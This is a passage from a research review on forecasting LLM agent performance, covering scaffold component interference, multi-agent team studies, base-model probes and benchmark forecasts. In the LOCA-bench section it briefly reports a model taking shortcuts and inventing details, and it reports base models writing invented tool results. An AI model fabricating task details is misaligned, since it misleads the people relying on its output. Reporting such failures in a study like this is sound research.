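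The individual figures are also noisy. Liu repeated 16 of the 8B combinations with ten random seeds. Adding memory to tools lowered the score by 0.104 in the original run but by only 0.006 over ten seeds. Adding reflection lowered it by 0.072 in the original run and 0.040 over ten seeds, and the agent with all five components still scored 0.056 below tools alone. So interference in the smaller model is real, but its largest single example was mostly random variation. The 70B results come from one run each.

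Interactions are hard to measure because each one combines four scores, each with its own error. Near a 50% success rate, a score from 100 pass-or-fail tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the four errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 10 points. Distinguishing an interaction of 5 points from zero would then take about 1,600 tasks per agent. Somewhat fewer would be enough if testing the agents on the same tasks makes some of the errors cancel.

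### A good fit that ranks the agents wrongly

Simple addition nevertheless seems to work well on the 8B data. A formula that gives each component a fixed effect explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Allowing for interactions between pairs raises this to 93.7%, but makes the formula worse at predicting the scores of combinations left out of the fit. Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently.

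That conclusion is too strong, since whether an agent has tools explains 86% of the variation on its own. Agents with tools averaged 0.204, compared with 0.043 for agents without them. Part of this gap comes from the test itself, because the tool block includes the command for submitting an answer, and agents without it had no agreed way to finish.

The additive formula is less helpful for choosing among the agents with tools, which is the hard part. It predicts the highest score, 0.240, for the agent that combines tools, structured reasoning and reflection, and 0.222 for the agent with tools alone. The actual scores were 0.271 and 0.284, so the agent with tools alone did better. Adding either structured reasoning or reflection to tools lowered the score, but adding both almost restored it.

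The best combination also depends on the task. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the 8B model solved 43% with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, but 24% with all five components. Removing only planning from the full agent raised its score to 42%. Based on the published scores, a developer who added components one at a time could find the best combination, because adding reflection to tools raises accuracy from 22% to 33%, and adding structured reasoning then raises it to 43%. This contradicts Liu's argument that such a developer would stop at tools alone.

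Liu does not establish why components interfere, but *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) describes one way it can happen. After a failed attempt at a database question, part of the scaffold saved facts such as the name of the relevant table. Another part wrote a plan for the next attempt, whose first step was to list all the tables. An agent given both followed the plan literally and listed the tables in four out of five attempts, although the saved facts made that step unnecessary. Agents solved 58.8% of tasks within five attempts with the plan alone and 52.9% with both.

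A forecaster who sees only a component's average effect may wrongly conclude that it does nothing. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026), a rule-based form of reflection changed a game-playing agent's F1 by as much as 0.140 on individual boards, raising it on some and lowering it on others, but the average change was −0.001.

### Teams of agents

The same question arises when the parts are whole agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

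- *Independent* agents work separately, and the scaffold joins their outputs without comparing them.
- *Decentralised* agents debate with one another over several rounds.
- In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, and its other members can also exchange messages directly.

The study tested these five designs with nine models on four benchmarks and with eight models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. Every design had the same tools, task prompts and average budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so a team had to divide among its members the tokens that a single agent could spend on one line of thought. The table gives average scores across models, with changes relative to the single agent's score.

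| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
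| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The best team result was a gain of 28 percentage points, and the worst was a loss of 40. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, so there is almost no general answer to whether teams help.

Judging by the agents' logs, the finance and Minecraft results may have differed so much because the finance work was easier to divide. A question about a company splits into regulatory news, official filings and effects on its operations. Three agents can research these at the same time, and the orchestrator combines their findings. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the item. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another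 the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. The messages between them used tokens that a single agent would have spent on the task.

### The 45% rule and the error figures

Kim and colleagues looked for a more general rule by fitting an equation to all 260 scores. In the equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z,$$

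where $z$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at $z = 0.17$, or a score of about 45%. According to this rule, a team helps on tasks where a single agent scores below 45% and hurts on tasks where it scores above that.

In a test on the 16 pairings of eight models with the two coding benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15. But taking the best of four gives teams several chances to win, and each score came from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points. If the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams instead, the rule is right in 13 pairings.

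The threshold is imprecise. The 0.040 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the 0.236 also loses significance ($p = 0.105$) when the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related. Kim and colleagues describe diminishing returns as their most robust finding, but they cite a different coefficient as passing this stricter test. That coefficient shows that systems of all kinds score higher where single agents score higher, but it does not show whether teams help.

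The study found that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. It attributes the difference to the orchestrator catching mistakes before they reach the final answer. Decentralised teams, whose members check one another, amplified errors by a factor of 7.8.

These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, which the study estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs, rather than the number of wrong answers. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for a single agent and 54% for a centralised team, so their failure rate was about 1.2 times the single agent's, not 17 times. In the equation, error amplification had no significant effect by itself, but its effect grew significantly worse as the single agent's score rose.

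### Explaining 37% and choosing correctly 87% of the time

Kim and colleagues' equation explains about 37% of the variation in performance, yet it identifies the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. Picking at random among the five designs would succeed 20% of the time, and an equation that used only the model's capability succeeded 54% of the time.

The 37% figure measures how well the equation predicted the scores themselves when the researchers repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the configurations and tested it on the rest. On this scale, 100% means perfect predictions and 0% means predictions no better than always guessing the average score. A simpler equation using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 36%, so measuring coordination adds little.

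The 87% figure concerns only which design scores highest, and an error that affects all the designs equally does not change their order. Suppose the equation predicts 50% for a centralised team and 45% for a single agent, but the benchmark is harder than expected and they score 30% and 25%. The equation still picks the better design, although both predictions are 20 points too high. That is good enough for a developer choosing a design, but it would mislead a safety tester who needed to know whether the system would pass a 40% threshold.

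Fairly accurate predictions can also lead to the wrong design. When Kim and colleagues tried the equation on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, its predictions for BrowseComp-Plus were off by an average of 7.7 percentage points. For all three models, it ranked the hybrid team first with a predicted score of 56%, but the hybrid teams scored 39%, 44% and 40%. The best teams were centralised or decentralised and scored 48% to 50%, so following the equation would have lowered the score by 6 to 9 points.

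These three failures amount to one, because the models had the same rating on the capability index and the equation made identical predictions for them. Still, the 87% came from held-out configurations, and the equation had been fitted to other combinations of the same models and benchmarks, so the figure is weak evidence that the equation would work for a new model.

### Trying the rule on customer service

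In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on a new kind of task. Their agents followed written policies to help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared a single agent with a centralised team, in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third gave advice on policy. They published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models.

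The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed their basic checks, and tied in the other one. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. Without a limit on its tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens to do so.

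The result counts against applying the rule to any team, but this team had a serious flaw. Its orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the database tools. When it ordered the database agent to change a record, the agent failed to carry out the order exactly as written about three-quarters of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the main experiment with it. They also could not determine whether teams become less useful as models improve, because the results varied too much between companies.

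Many reported advantages of teams may come from extra computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts, giving the single agent and each team the same number of thinking tokens. The single agent matched or beat the teams unless the experimenters made it sufficiently worse at using its input text. This suggests that a team is more likely to help when one agent cannot make good use of all of its input.

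### A richer scaffold that lowers the score

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests how well agents handle long inputs. In one of its 15 basic tasks, the agent collects exam times from course pages and emails and puts them in a spreadsheet. A program can add more courses and messages without changing the instructions, so the agent has more to read for the same task. With a simple ReAct loop, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks when the relevant material came to 8,000 tokens, but 34% at 128,000 tokens.

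A scaffold with more features can lower an agent's score. Zeng and colleagues tried Anthropic's own Claude Agent scaffold, which can summarise old text and give part of the work to subagents, and the score at 128,000 tokens fell from 34.0% to 26.7%. In some runs, the model started many subagents to gather course information without giving them the tools they needed. The subagents returned nothing useful, and the model had to do the work itself with much of its context already used up. It then took shortcuts and invented some of the details.

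With 75 tasks, a fall of 7.3 points could easily be chance, so the logs are better evidence of a problem than the score. Another Anthropic feature, *programmatic tool calling*, had a much larger effect, raising the score to 49.3%, almost double that of the Claude Agent scaffold. With this feature, the model writes a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result, which keeps long intermediate outputs out of the model's input. Zeng and colleagues' own version of the feature reached 40.0%, so components with the same name and purpose can have quite different effects.

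The effects of the other components depended on the model. A tool for saving notes raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 44.0% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 21.3% to 30.7%, but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 8.0%. Programmatic tool calling raised the scores of all four models.

### Help without new facts or tools

A scaffold can also raise a score without giving the model any new information. Using ARC-AGI-3, Rodionov developed an instruction that encourages an agent to stop and report difficulties. The instruction also raised average scores in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 percentage points, with no consistent direction.

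In a further experiment on ARC-AGI-3, Rodionov changed how lost games are restarted. The agent already had instructions to restart after losing and to avoid restarting at other times. In the new version, the agent had to report the loss, and a small program restarted the game. The table compares this agent with a specialised one, which must also keep a written account of how the game works and has its records organised by level and attempt. The specialised agent receives no additional rules or solutions.

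| Model and reasoning effort | Stop-and-report instruction | With scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

Scripted restarts alone closed between about a third and three-fifths of the gap. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since token use nearly tripled with GPT-5.5 at high effort. But with GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, the gain was 7 points and token use rose by only 11%.

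The specialised agent's lead falls from 18 points in the weakest configuration to 7 in the strongest, where only 9 points were left to gain. It gained 76% of the available points in the strongest configuration, compared with 28% in the weakest. Its guidance was therefore still useful, and the smaller lead may not mean that better models need less of it.

More experience did not always improve agents' scores. Rodionov let agents solve seven tutorial mazes before the scored one. The tutorials lowered the scores of both GPT-5.5 agents at extra-high and maximum effort. They raised the scores of both GPT-5.6 Sol agents at extra-high effort, but had mixed effects at maximum effort. A forecaster who knew only that the tutorials were relevant would not have predicted these results.

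### Which regularities should survive new models?

A pattern that follows from the task or from a fixed limit is more likely to last than one that follows from a weakness of current models. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide examples of both kinds in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They varied planning, tools and the handling of long histories across 176 settings, using three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and one Mistral model.

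Shortening old history helped most when the model's context window was small, mainly because it kept runs from exceeding the limit and ending. This should hold for future models too. A forecaster can check how often an agent's runs reach the limit, and expect little benefit from shortening if they rarely do.

The effect of planning changed with the model's ability. Weaker models solved more tasks with a plan because they kept working long enough to attempt an edit. Stronger models solved about as many tasks with a plan as without one, but at lower cost, because the plan cut out unnecessary checks after the edit. In Liu's experiment, by contrast, planning lowered the 8B model's average score, although those agents had only four steps and little to plan. The effect of planning can therefore depend on both the model and the length of the task.

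Interference may also fade as models improve, at least on short questions. On HotpotQA, the best combination of components beat all five together by 32% with the 8B Llama model, 19% with the 70B model, and less than 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. But Opus 4.5 is stronger than all of these, and its subagents still wasted much of its context on long tasks, so models may learn to ignore unnecessary instructions before they learn to manage subagents.

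The contrast between finance and PlanCraft should last longer, because a recipe's steps depend on one another however good the model is. A stronger orchestrator might avoid the loss by not using a team when the job doesn't need one, but it would then be working as a single agent. Kim and colleagues calculated the 45% threshold from the average and spread of scores in their own data, not from the structure of the task, so a different set of models or benchmarks could change it.

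## What does a base model reveal before it is made into an agent?

All the forecasts so far start from models that already work as agents. By then, the developer has usually paid for post-training. A test that worked on base models would help the developer choose which one to train further and give safety testers earlier notice of what the finished agent might do.

### Smooth loss, sudden skills

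Developers can predict a base model's *pretraining loss* very well before they train it. This loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes how OpenAI forecast a measure of this kind for GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a curve to small models that together needed about 0.1% of GPT-4's resources, then extended the curve.

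The loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions about every kind of text, which helps keep its curve smooth. A single skill, such as adding four-digit numbers, affects so few of those predictions that a model can gain it without visibly changing the curve. Bowman therefore compares investing in a larger model to "buying a mystery box". A company can be confident that it will get valuable new abilities, but it cannot predict which ones.

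*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so it cannot be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance without such a change, using about eight times as much compute.

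Wei and colleagues found that some enhancements also work only above a certain scale, so anyone who tried them only on small models would have rejected them. Chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Fine-tuning on instructions lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but helped a much larger one.

### Did the scoring create the jumps?

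*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. The arithmetic is the same as for an agent's chain of steps. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability $p$ gets the whole sum right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the share of correct sums rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. On a test with 100 sums, the model with $p = 0.3$ would probably score zero, even though it gets 30% of the digits right.

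When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong sums, the GPT-3 models' arithmetic improved smoothly with size. It also improved smoothly under the original scoring once they added enough questions to measure very low scores. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a set of over 200 tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

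Scoring does not explain every case. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls below a certain point, even when they are measured with continuous scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, also reports sharp changes in continuous scores and internal representations during single training runs.

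Gradual improvement doesn't guarantee a usable forecast either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined attempts to predict task scores from pretraining loss. A linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

For agents, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because a program that still fails its tests is not much use. But Schaeffer and colleagues give forecasters a reason to also track a steadier measure, such as reliability per step, which may be improving while the all-or-nothing score is still zero.

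### From ordinary benchmarks to agent scores

Training a series of models just to fit a curve is expensive. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 public base models from 21 families. Some families gain much more ability than others from the same amount of compute, so a single curve based on compute could not fit them all. They therefore compared the models by their scores on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, maths and programming.

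They looked for a few weighted combinations of these scores that would account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding one for reasoning and one for programming brought the total to about 97%. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are a model's values on these three factors, its score $Y$ on some other task is approximately

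$$\text{logit}(Y) = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3 + b,$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ depend on the task. Within a family, each factor rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. The formula gives an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near zero and steep in the middle. With five models spread along such a curve, the rise can look like a jump, but with dozens its shape becomes visible.

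Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the formula to the 47 models that took no more compute to train than Llama 2 7B, then predicted how the 30 larger ones would perform. For arithmetic, they fitted it to even weaker models. Their forecasts of four supposedly emergent abilities were much more accurate than forecasts from compute alone. They published their formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts for the four abilities held up when they tested them on 20 models that came out later, including the far larger Llama 3.1 405B.

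To predict how well agents perform, they used post-trained models and two collections of tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They set aside the best tenth of the models and fitted the formula to the rest. Although those models had scored much lower, the formula accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on both collections and Claude 2's on AgentBench. HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, had a large weight in the formula for both collections.

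They forecast the gain from chain of thought by fitting two curves, one to models' scores on the GSM8K maths problems without it and one to their scores with it. The distance between the curves is the expected gain. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted stronger models' scores well. The gain from chain of thought also grew as models improved, much more than the gain from *self-consistency*, which here meant taking the most common of five answers.

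These were real forecasts, but the agent test consists of only three scores from two models. The method also needs nearly complete benchmark results, whereas *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found 77% of the entries missing. A newer method that uses whatever scores each model has did better on this data. The agent formula also starts from models that have already had post-training, so it doesn't show how much a base model reveals by itself.

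### Why base models fail as agents

A base model's score in a scaffold can be a poor guide to how well it will perform after post-training. In METR's experiment, the base version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the chip maker Nvidia, ran six newer base models on SWE-bench Verified. Five solved nothing, although their post-trained versions solve between 39% and 81% of the problems. The other, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 20%, but its post-trained version ranks fourth of the six.

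These failures reveal little about programming ability. A base model continues text, and it can continue a scaffold's record of requests and results in many ways. In one of Yu and colleagues' trials, the prompt ended exactly where a tool call should begin. The base model wrote ordinary prose 48% of the time, and more than half of those responses included an invented tool result or user message. A scaffold cannot run a command that the model never properly requests, so a model that fails at this step scores zero however well it can program.

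### Turning successful runs into questions

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, avoided this problem by asking base models questions instead of having them act. They had noticed that six models with almost the same base score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. To get closer to an agent's work, they turned parts of successful attempts by agents and people into about 6,000 questions on software engineering and web research.

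A base model can answer two types of question about software repair by continuing text, especially after a few worked examples. In the first, the model reads a bug report and the first steps of a repair, then picks the best next plan. The wrong options are plans from later in the same run. In the second, it writes the next command. Scores on these questions correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified results after post-training than MMLU scores did.

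However, many of the questions are faulty. Yu and colleagues checked 1,682 of the software questions and found that 43% did not have exactly one correct answer that matched the answer key. One question listed the same sentence as options A and C but accepted only A.

The benchmark still ranked models well. A *rank correlation* compares two orderings and runs from 1, if they are identical, to −1, if one is the reverse of the other. Across ten base models, Yu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between average scores on APTBench's software questions and scores on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. The web research questions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the same SWE-bench Verified scores. Since the research questions predicted coding success as well as the software questions did, APTBench may largely measure general ability, like the biggest factor in Ruan and colleagues'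 analysis.

### A scaffold written for base models

A year later, many of the same researchers let base models act after all. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, adapted existing scaffolds so that the whole job becomes a document for the model to continue. Their method, ASAP, makes three changes:

- Each step has a heading, some reasoning, a command between simple tags and the command's output, much like the logs and structured text that models see in pretraining.
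- The document opens with three steps from another model's run, which may show relevant files but not the fix.
- If the model submits without editing anything, or keeps repeating a command, the scaffold gives it one hint. If it then makes the same mistake again, the run ends.

The document's format matters most. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B solved 4% when the document used JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when it used ASAP's format. Without the three borrowed steps, it still solved 24%. Across the full benchmark, six base models solved between 4% and 39%, depending on the model and the scaffold that ASAP adapted. Standard scaffolds, in which base models score near zero, therefore don't show the large differences between them.

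ASAP also records where each attempt fails. Qin and colleagues used it to follow one of their own models through pretraining. Adding question-and-answer and instruction data raised the share of valid tool calls from 80% to 97%, but the model still solved only 10% of the tasks. The next stage added longer inputs and records of agents at work, after which the model edited and tested code more often and solved 27%. Because both were added at once, it is unclear which mattered more. The results show that a model can learn to call tools correctly well before it can finish a job.

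Post-training can have very different effects on similar base models. With ASAP, the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 solved 34% and 38% of the tasks, while their post-trained versions solved 49% and 74% in the ordinary scaffold. The base models edited files and ran tests, but after a failed test they made another valid edit only about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% after post-training. When Qin and colleagues gave four base models the same light fine-tuning, the models' ranking did not change, but the researchers do not treat this as evidence that ASAP fully predicts post-trained performance.

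The score to be predicted also varies. The post-trained Qwen model scored 49% in that comparison, but Yu and colleagues list its score on the same benchmark as 69%. A forecast from a base model therefore has to specify the future agent's scaffold as well as its post-training.

### Finding the decisive step

Yu and colleagues developed a method that uses a successful run to bring the base model to the point where a task is nearly solved. Suppose an agent reads several files, makes an edit that doesn't fix the bug, makes a second edit that does, and then tidies up the code. The second edit is the *decisive step*. The method finds it and tests the base model there:

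1. A strong post-trained model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, attempts a task in mini-SWE-agent. The researchers keep a run that succeeds.
2. A program replays the run in a fresh copy of the software and runs the task's own tests on the code as it stood after different edits.
3. The program identifies the first edit after which the tests pass.
4. The base model receives the record of everything before that edit, and the researchers measure how likely it is to find a solution from there.

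If $C$ is the set of steps that change the code, $P_{\le T}$ is the combined result of all changes up to step $T$, and $V$ equals 1 when the tests pass, the decisive step is

$$T^* = \min\{T \in C : V(P_{\le T}) = 1\}.$$

The program runs the tests at the middle edit first and then keeps halving the range, so it doesn't have to run them after every edit. This works as long as later edits don't break the solution.

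Yu and colleagues measure the base model's chances in three ways. The *likelihood* probe calculates the probability that the model would write the recorded edit, including any accompanying explanation. It adds up $-\log_2 p$ over the edit's tokens and divides by the length in bytes, so that models that split text into tokens differently can be compared. On one set of runs, Nemotron 3 Nano scored 0.149 bits per byte and Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.092, where lower is better. At these rates, Qwen is about seven million times as likely as Nemotron to write a given 400-byte edit exactly. Qwen would still write it only about once in 120 billion attempts, so testers could not find this difference by sampling and have to calculate it from the probabilities.

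An exact match is too strict, though, because many different edits can fix the same bug. In the *choice* probe, the base model instead picks the edit that works from a set of four. The three wrong edits come from other strong models, and each failed the tests when the researchers applied it at the same point. The ten base models scored between 29% and 51% on DeepSWE, a separate benchmark of long software tasks, compared with 25% for guessing.

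In the *continuation* probe, the base model takes over the task for up to three steps. The scaffold supplies the opening characters of each tool call so that the model is less likely to write prose instead. On runs from SWE-bench Verified, the ten models solved between 27% and 78% of the tasks, counting a task as solved if any of 16 attempts passed the tests.

### How far to trust ten models

The table gives each probe's rank correlation with post-trained scores on SWE-bench Verified. The columns show which benchmark the successful runs came from.

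| Probe | Runs from DeepSWE | Runs from SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the recorded edit | 0.964 | 0.915 |
| Choice among four edits | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| Continuation, 16 attempts | 0.952 | 0.988 |
| Continuation, 32 attempts | 0.951 | 0.906 |

Yu and colleagues' headline rank correlations of 0.964, 0.903 and 0.988 are the best results for each of their three probes. Only the first comes from a different benchmark than the one they were predicting. With ten models, a correlation of 0.988 means that one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, in this case Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose post-trained scores differ by 0.6 points.

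Among ordinary code tests, rank correlations ranged from 0.830 for RepoBench XFirst, which tests code completion using other files in a project, to −0.394 for HumanEval. HumanEval was important in Ruan and colleagues' 2024 formula for agents, but by 2026 a developer who used it to choose among these ten base models would have tended to pick the worse ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that scores on such tests now bunch too closely together. On MBPP, which like HumanEval tests short functions, the models score between 67% and 86%, and the rank correlation is only 0.091. But bunching cannot be the whole reason, because RepoBench scores are even closer together and predict best.

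Ten models are too few to separate the better methods. Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but by a standard approximation the 95% interval for the choice probe's 0.867 runs from about 0.5 to 0.97, which includes RepoBench's 0.830. APTBench did about as well as the choice probe despite its faulty questions. The idea of the decisive step also has only modest support so far, since averaging the likelihood over every step of the run only lowered the result from 0.964 to 0.915.

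The post-trained scores range from 39% to 81%, and models that far apart are much easier to rank than the closely matched models a developer would usually choose between. Each company also used its own post-training, so as a partial check, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the base models on identical data. The results matched the order that all three probes predicted from one set of runs. With runs from other benchmarks, some of the probes agreed less well.

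Agreement also weakens when the future task is different. Agreement with Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores fell to 0.833 for the DeepSWE likelihood probe and 0.796 for the choice probe, but stayed at 0.930 for continuation with 32 attempts. Kimi K2 accounts for part of the drop because it ranks fourth of the ten models on software repairs but eighth on command-line tasks.

Forecasts are more reliable when the model tested is more similar to the model being forecast. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) took regular snapshots of one model during pretraining and gave each the same post-training. A formula fitted to the early snapshots then tracked the tool-use scores of later ones. A developer can use such a formula to decide when to stop pretraining, but this result doesn't show that the formula would work for another company's model.

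Predicting which problems a model will learn to solve is also harder than ranking whole models. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared forecasts of the gain on each problem. For two base models, the best signal from the base model itself had correlations of 0.28 and 0.16 with the actual gains, while the gains of another post-trained version of the same base model had correlations of 0.37 and 0.28. So if an earlier agent exists, testing it can reveal more about the next one than studying the base model further.

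### No successful run to replay

The decisive-step method requires a successful run and a test that can confirm it, so it can rank base models only on tasks that some agent already completes. It cannot be applied to the 27 SWE-bench tasks that no agent in Bulut's data had solved, or to an ability that no system has shown.

Much of the base model's success also depends on the borrowed steps. The base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro solved nothing on SWE-bench Verified by itself, but it solved 78% of the selected tasks within 16 attempts when it started at the decisive step, after a stronger agent had found the relevant files and perhaps made part of the repair. The same model solved only 42% when the runs came from DeepSWE. Yu and colleagues use these figures only to rank models, not to forecast their scores after post-training.

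The gap between 0% and 78% offers a limited test of a better scaffold, since it shows that the base model can often finish a repair when given the right context and format. A forecaster with a particular tool in mind could also write that tool's output into the record by hand and see whether the model uses it. But the forecaster has to think of the tool first, and a poor result might only mean that the model needs training to use the tool, as GPT-3 did with WebGPT's browser.

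Such tests can also miss abilities that nobody has yet thought to try. According to Bowman, researchers did not discover that GPT-3 could reason in written steps, known as chain of thought, until several months after its broad release. The model's weights already made this possible, but a tester who built probes from the successful prompts of the time would have had no examples of it. Ruan and colleagues could later forecast how much chain of thought would help stronger models because the technique was known by then and they could measure its effect on weaker ones.

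## How accurate have numerical forecasts of agent performance been?

Formulas for new pairings and tests of base models both require an existing model. To forecast agent performance a year ahead, forecasters usually extend the trend in past results, without separating the model's contribution to each gain from the scaffold's. The target dates of several such forecasts have now passed.

### From release date to benchmark score

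In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published a method that needs only a date. It uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. If $x$ is a release date, $z$ the rating of the best model at that date and $y$ its score on a benchmark, the method assumes that

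$$z = cx + d, \qquad \text{logit}(y) = ez + f.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $\text{logit}(y) = ecx + ed + f$, so the forecast score rises linearly over time in logits. The rating drops out of the final formula, but it helps with the fitting because the second equation can be fitted to every model with a rating and a score, while the first can be fitted only to the few models that were the best of their time.

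Pimpale and colleagues tested six versions of the method on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each version to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for the best models in percentage points, measured as the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses. The last column uses a general-ability factor, like the one Ruan and colleagues extracted from benchmark scores, instead of the Elo rating.

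| Forecast starts from | Straight to the score | Through the Elo rating | Through the general-ability factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

For agents, they used the second-best version, which predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date and then its performance from that rating. They chose it because nearly all leading models have a public Elo rating, but many lack some of the benchmark scores. An error of 9.5 points would be respectable for a forecast a year ahead, but some of the test periods lasted only two months, and the six benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning and following instructions rather than work as an agent.

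Chat ratings also predict agent performance only loosely. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had chat ratings of 1285 and 1284, but they solved 21% and 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the same simple scaffold.

### The plain scaffold caught up

Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. For the *low-elicitation* forecast, they ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python session and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For the *high-elicitation* forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards, where teams often used more computation or prompts written for the benchmark. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best leaderboard entry known to use that model.

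For January 2026, they forecast 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the best actual score at the end of 2025 as 81%, so the high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high. The low-elicitation forecast was about 23 points too low, since the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent reached 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5 in the results that Guo and colleagues collected. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so anyone could have built this agent by the forecast date, even if the published run came a little later.

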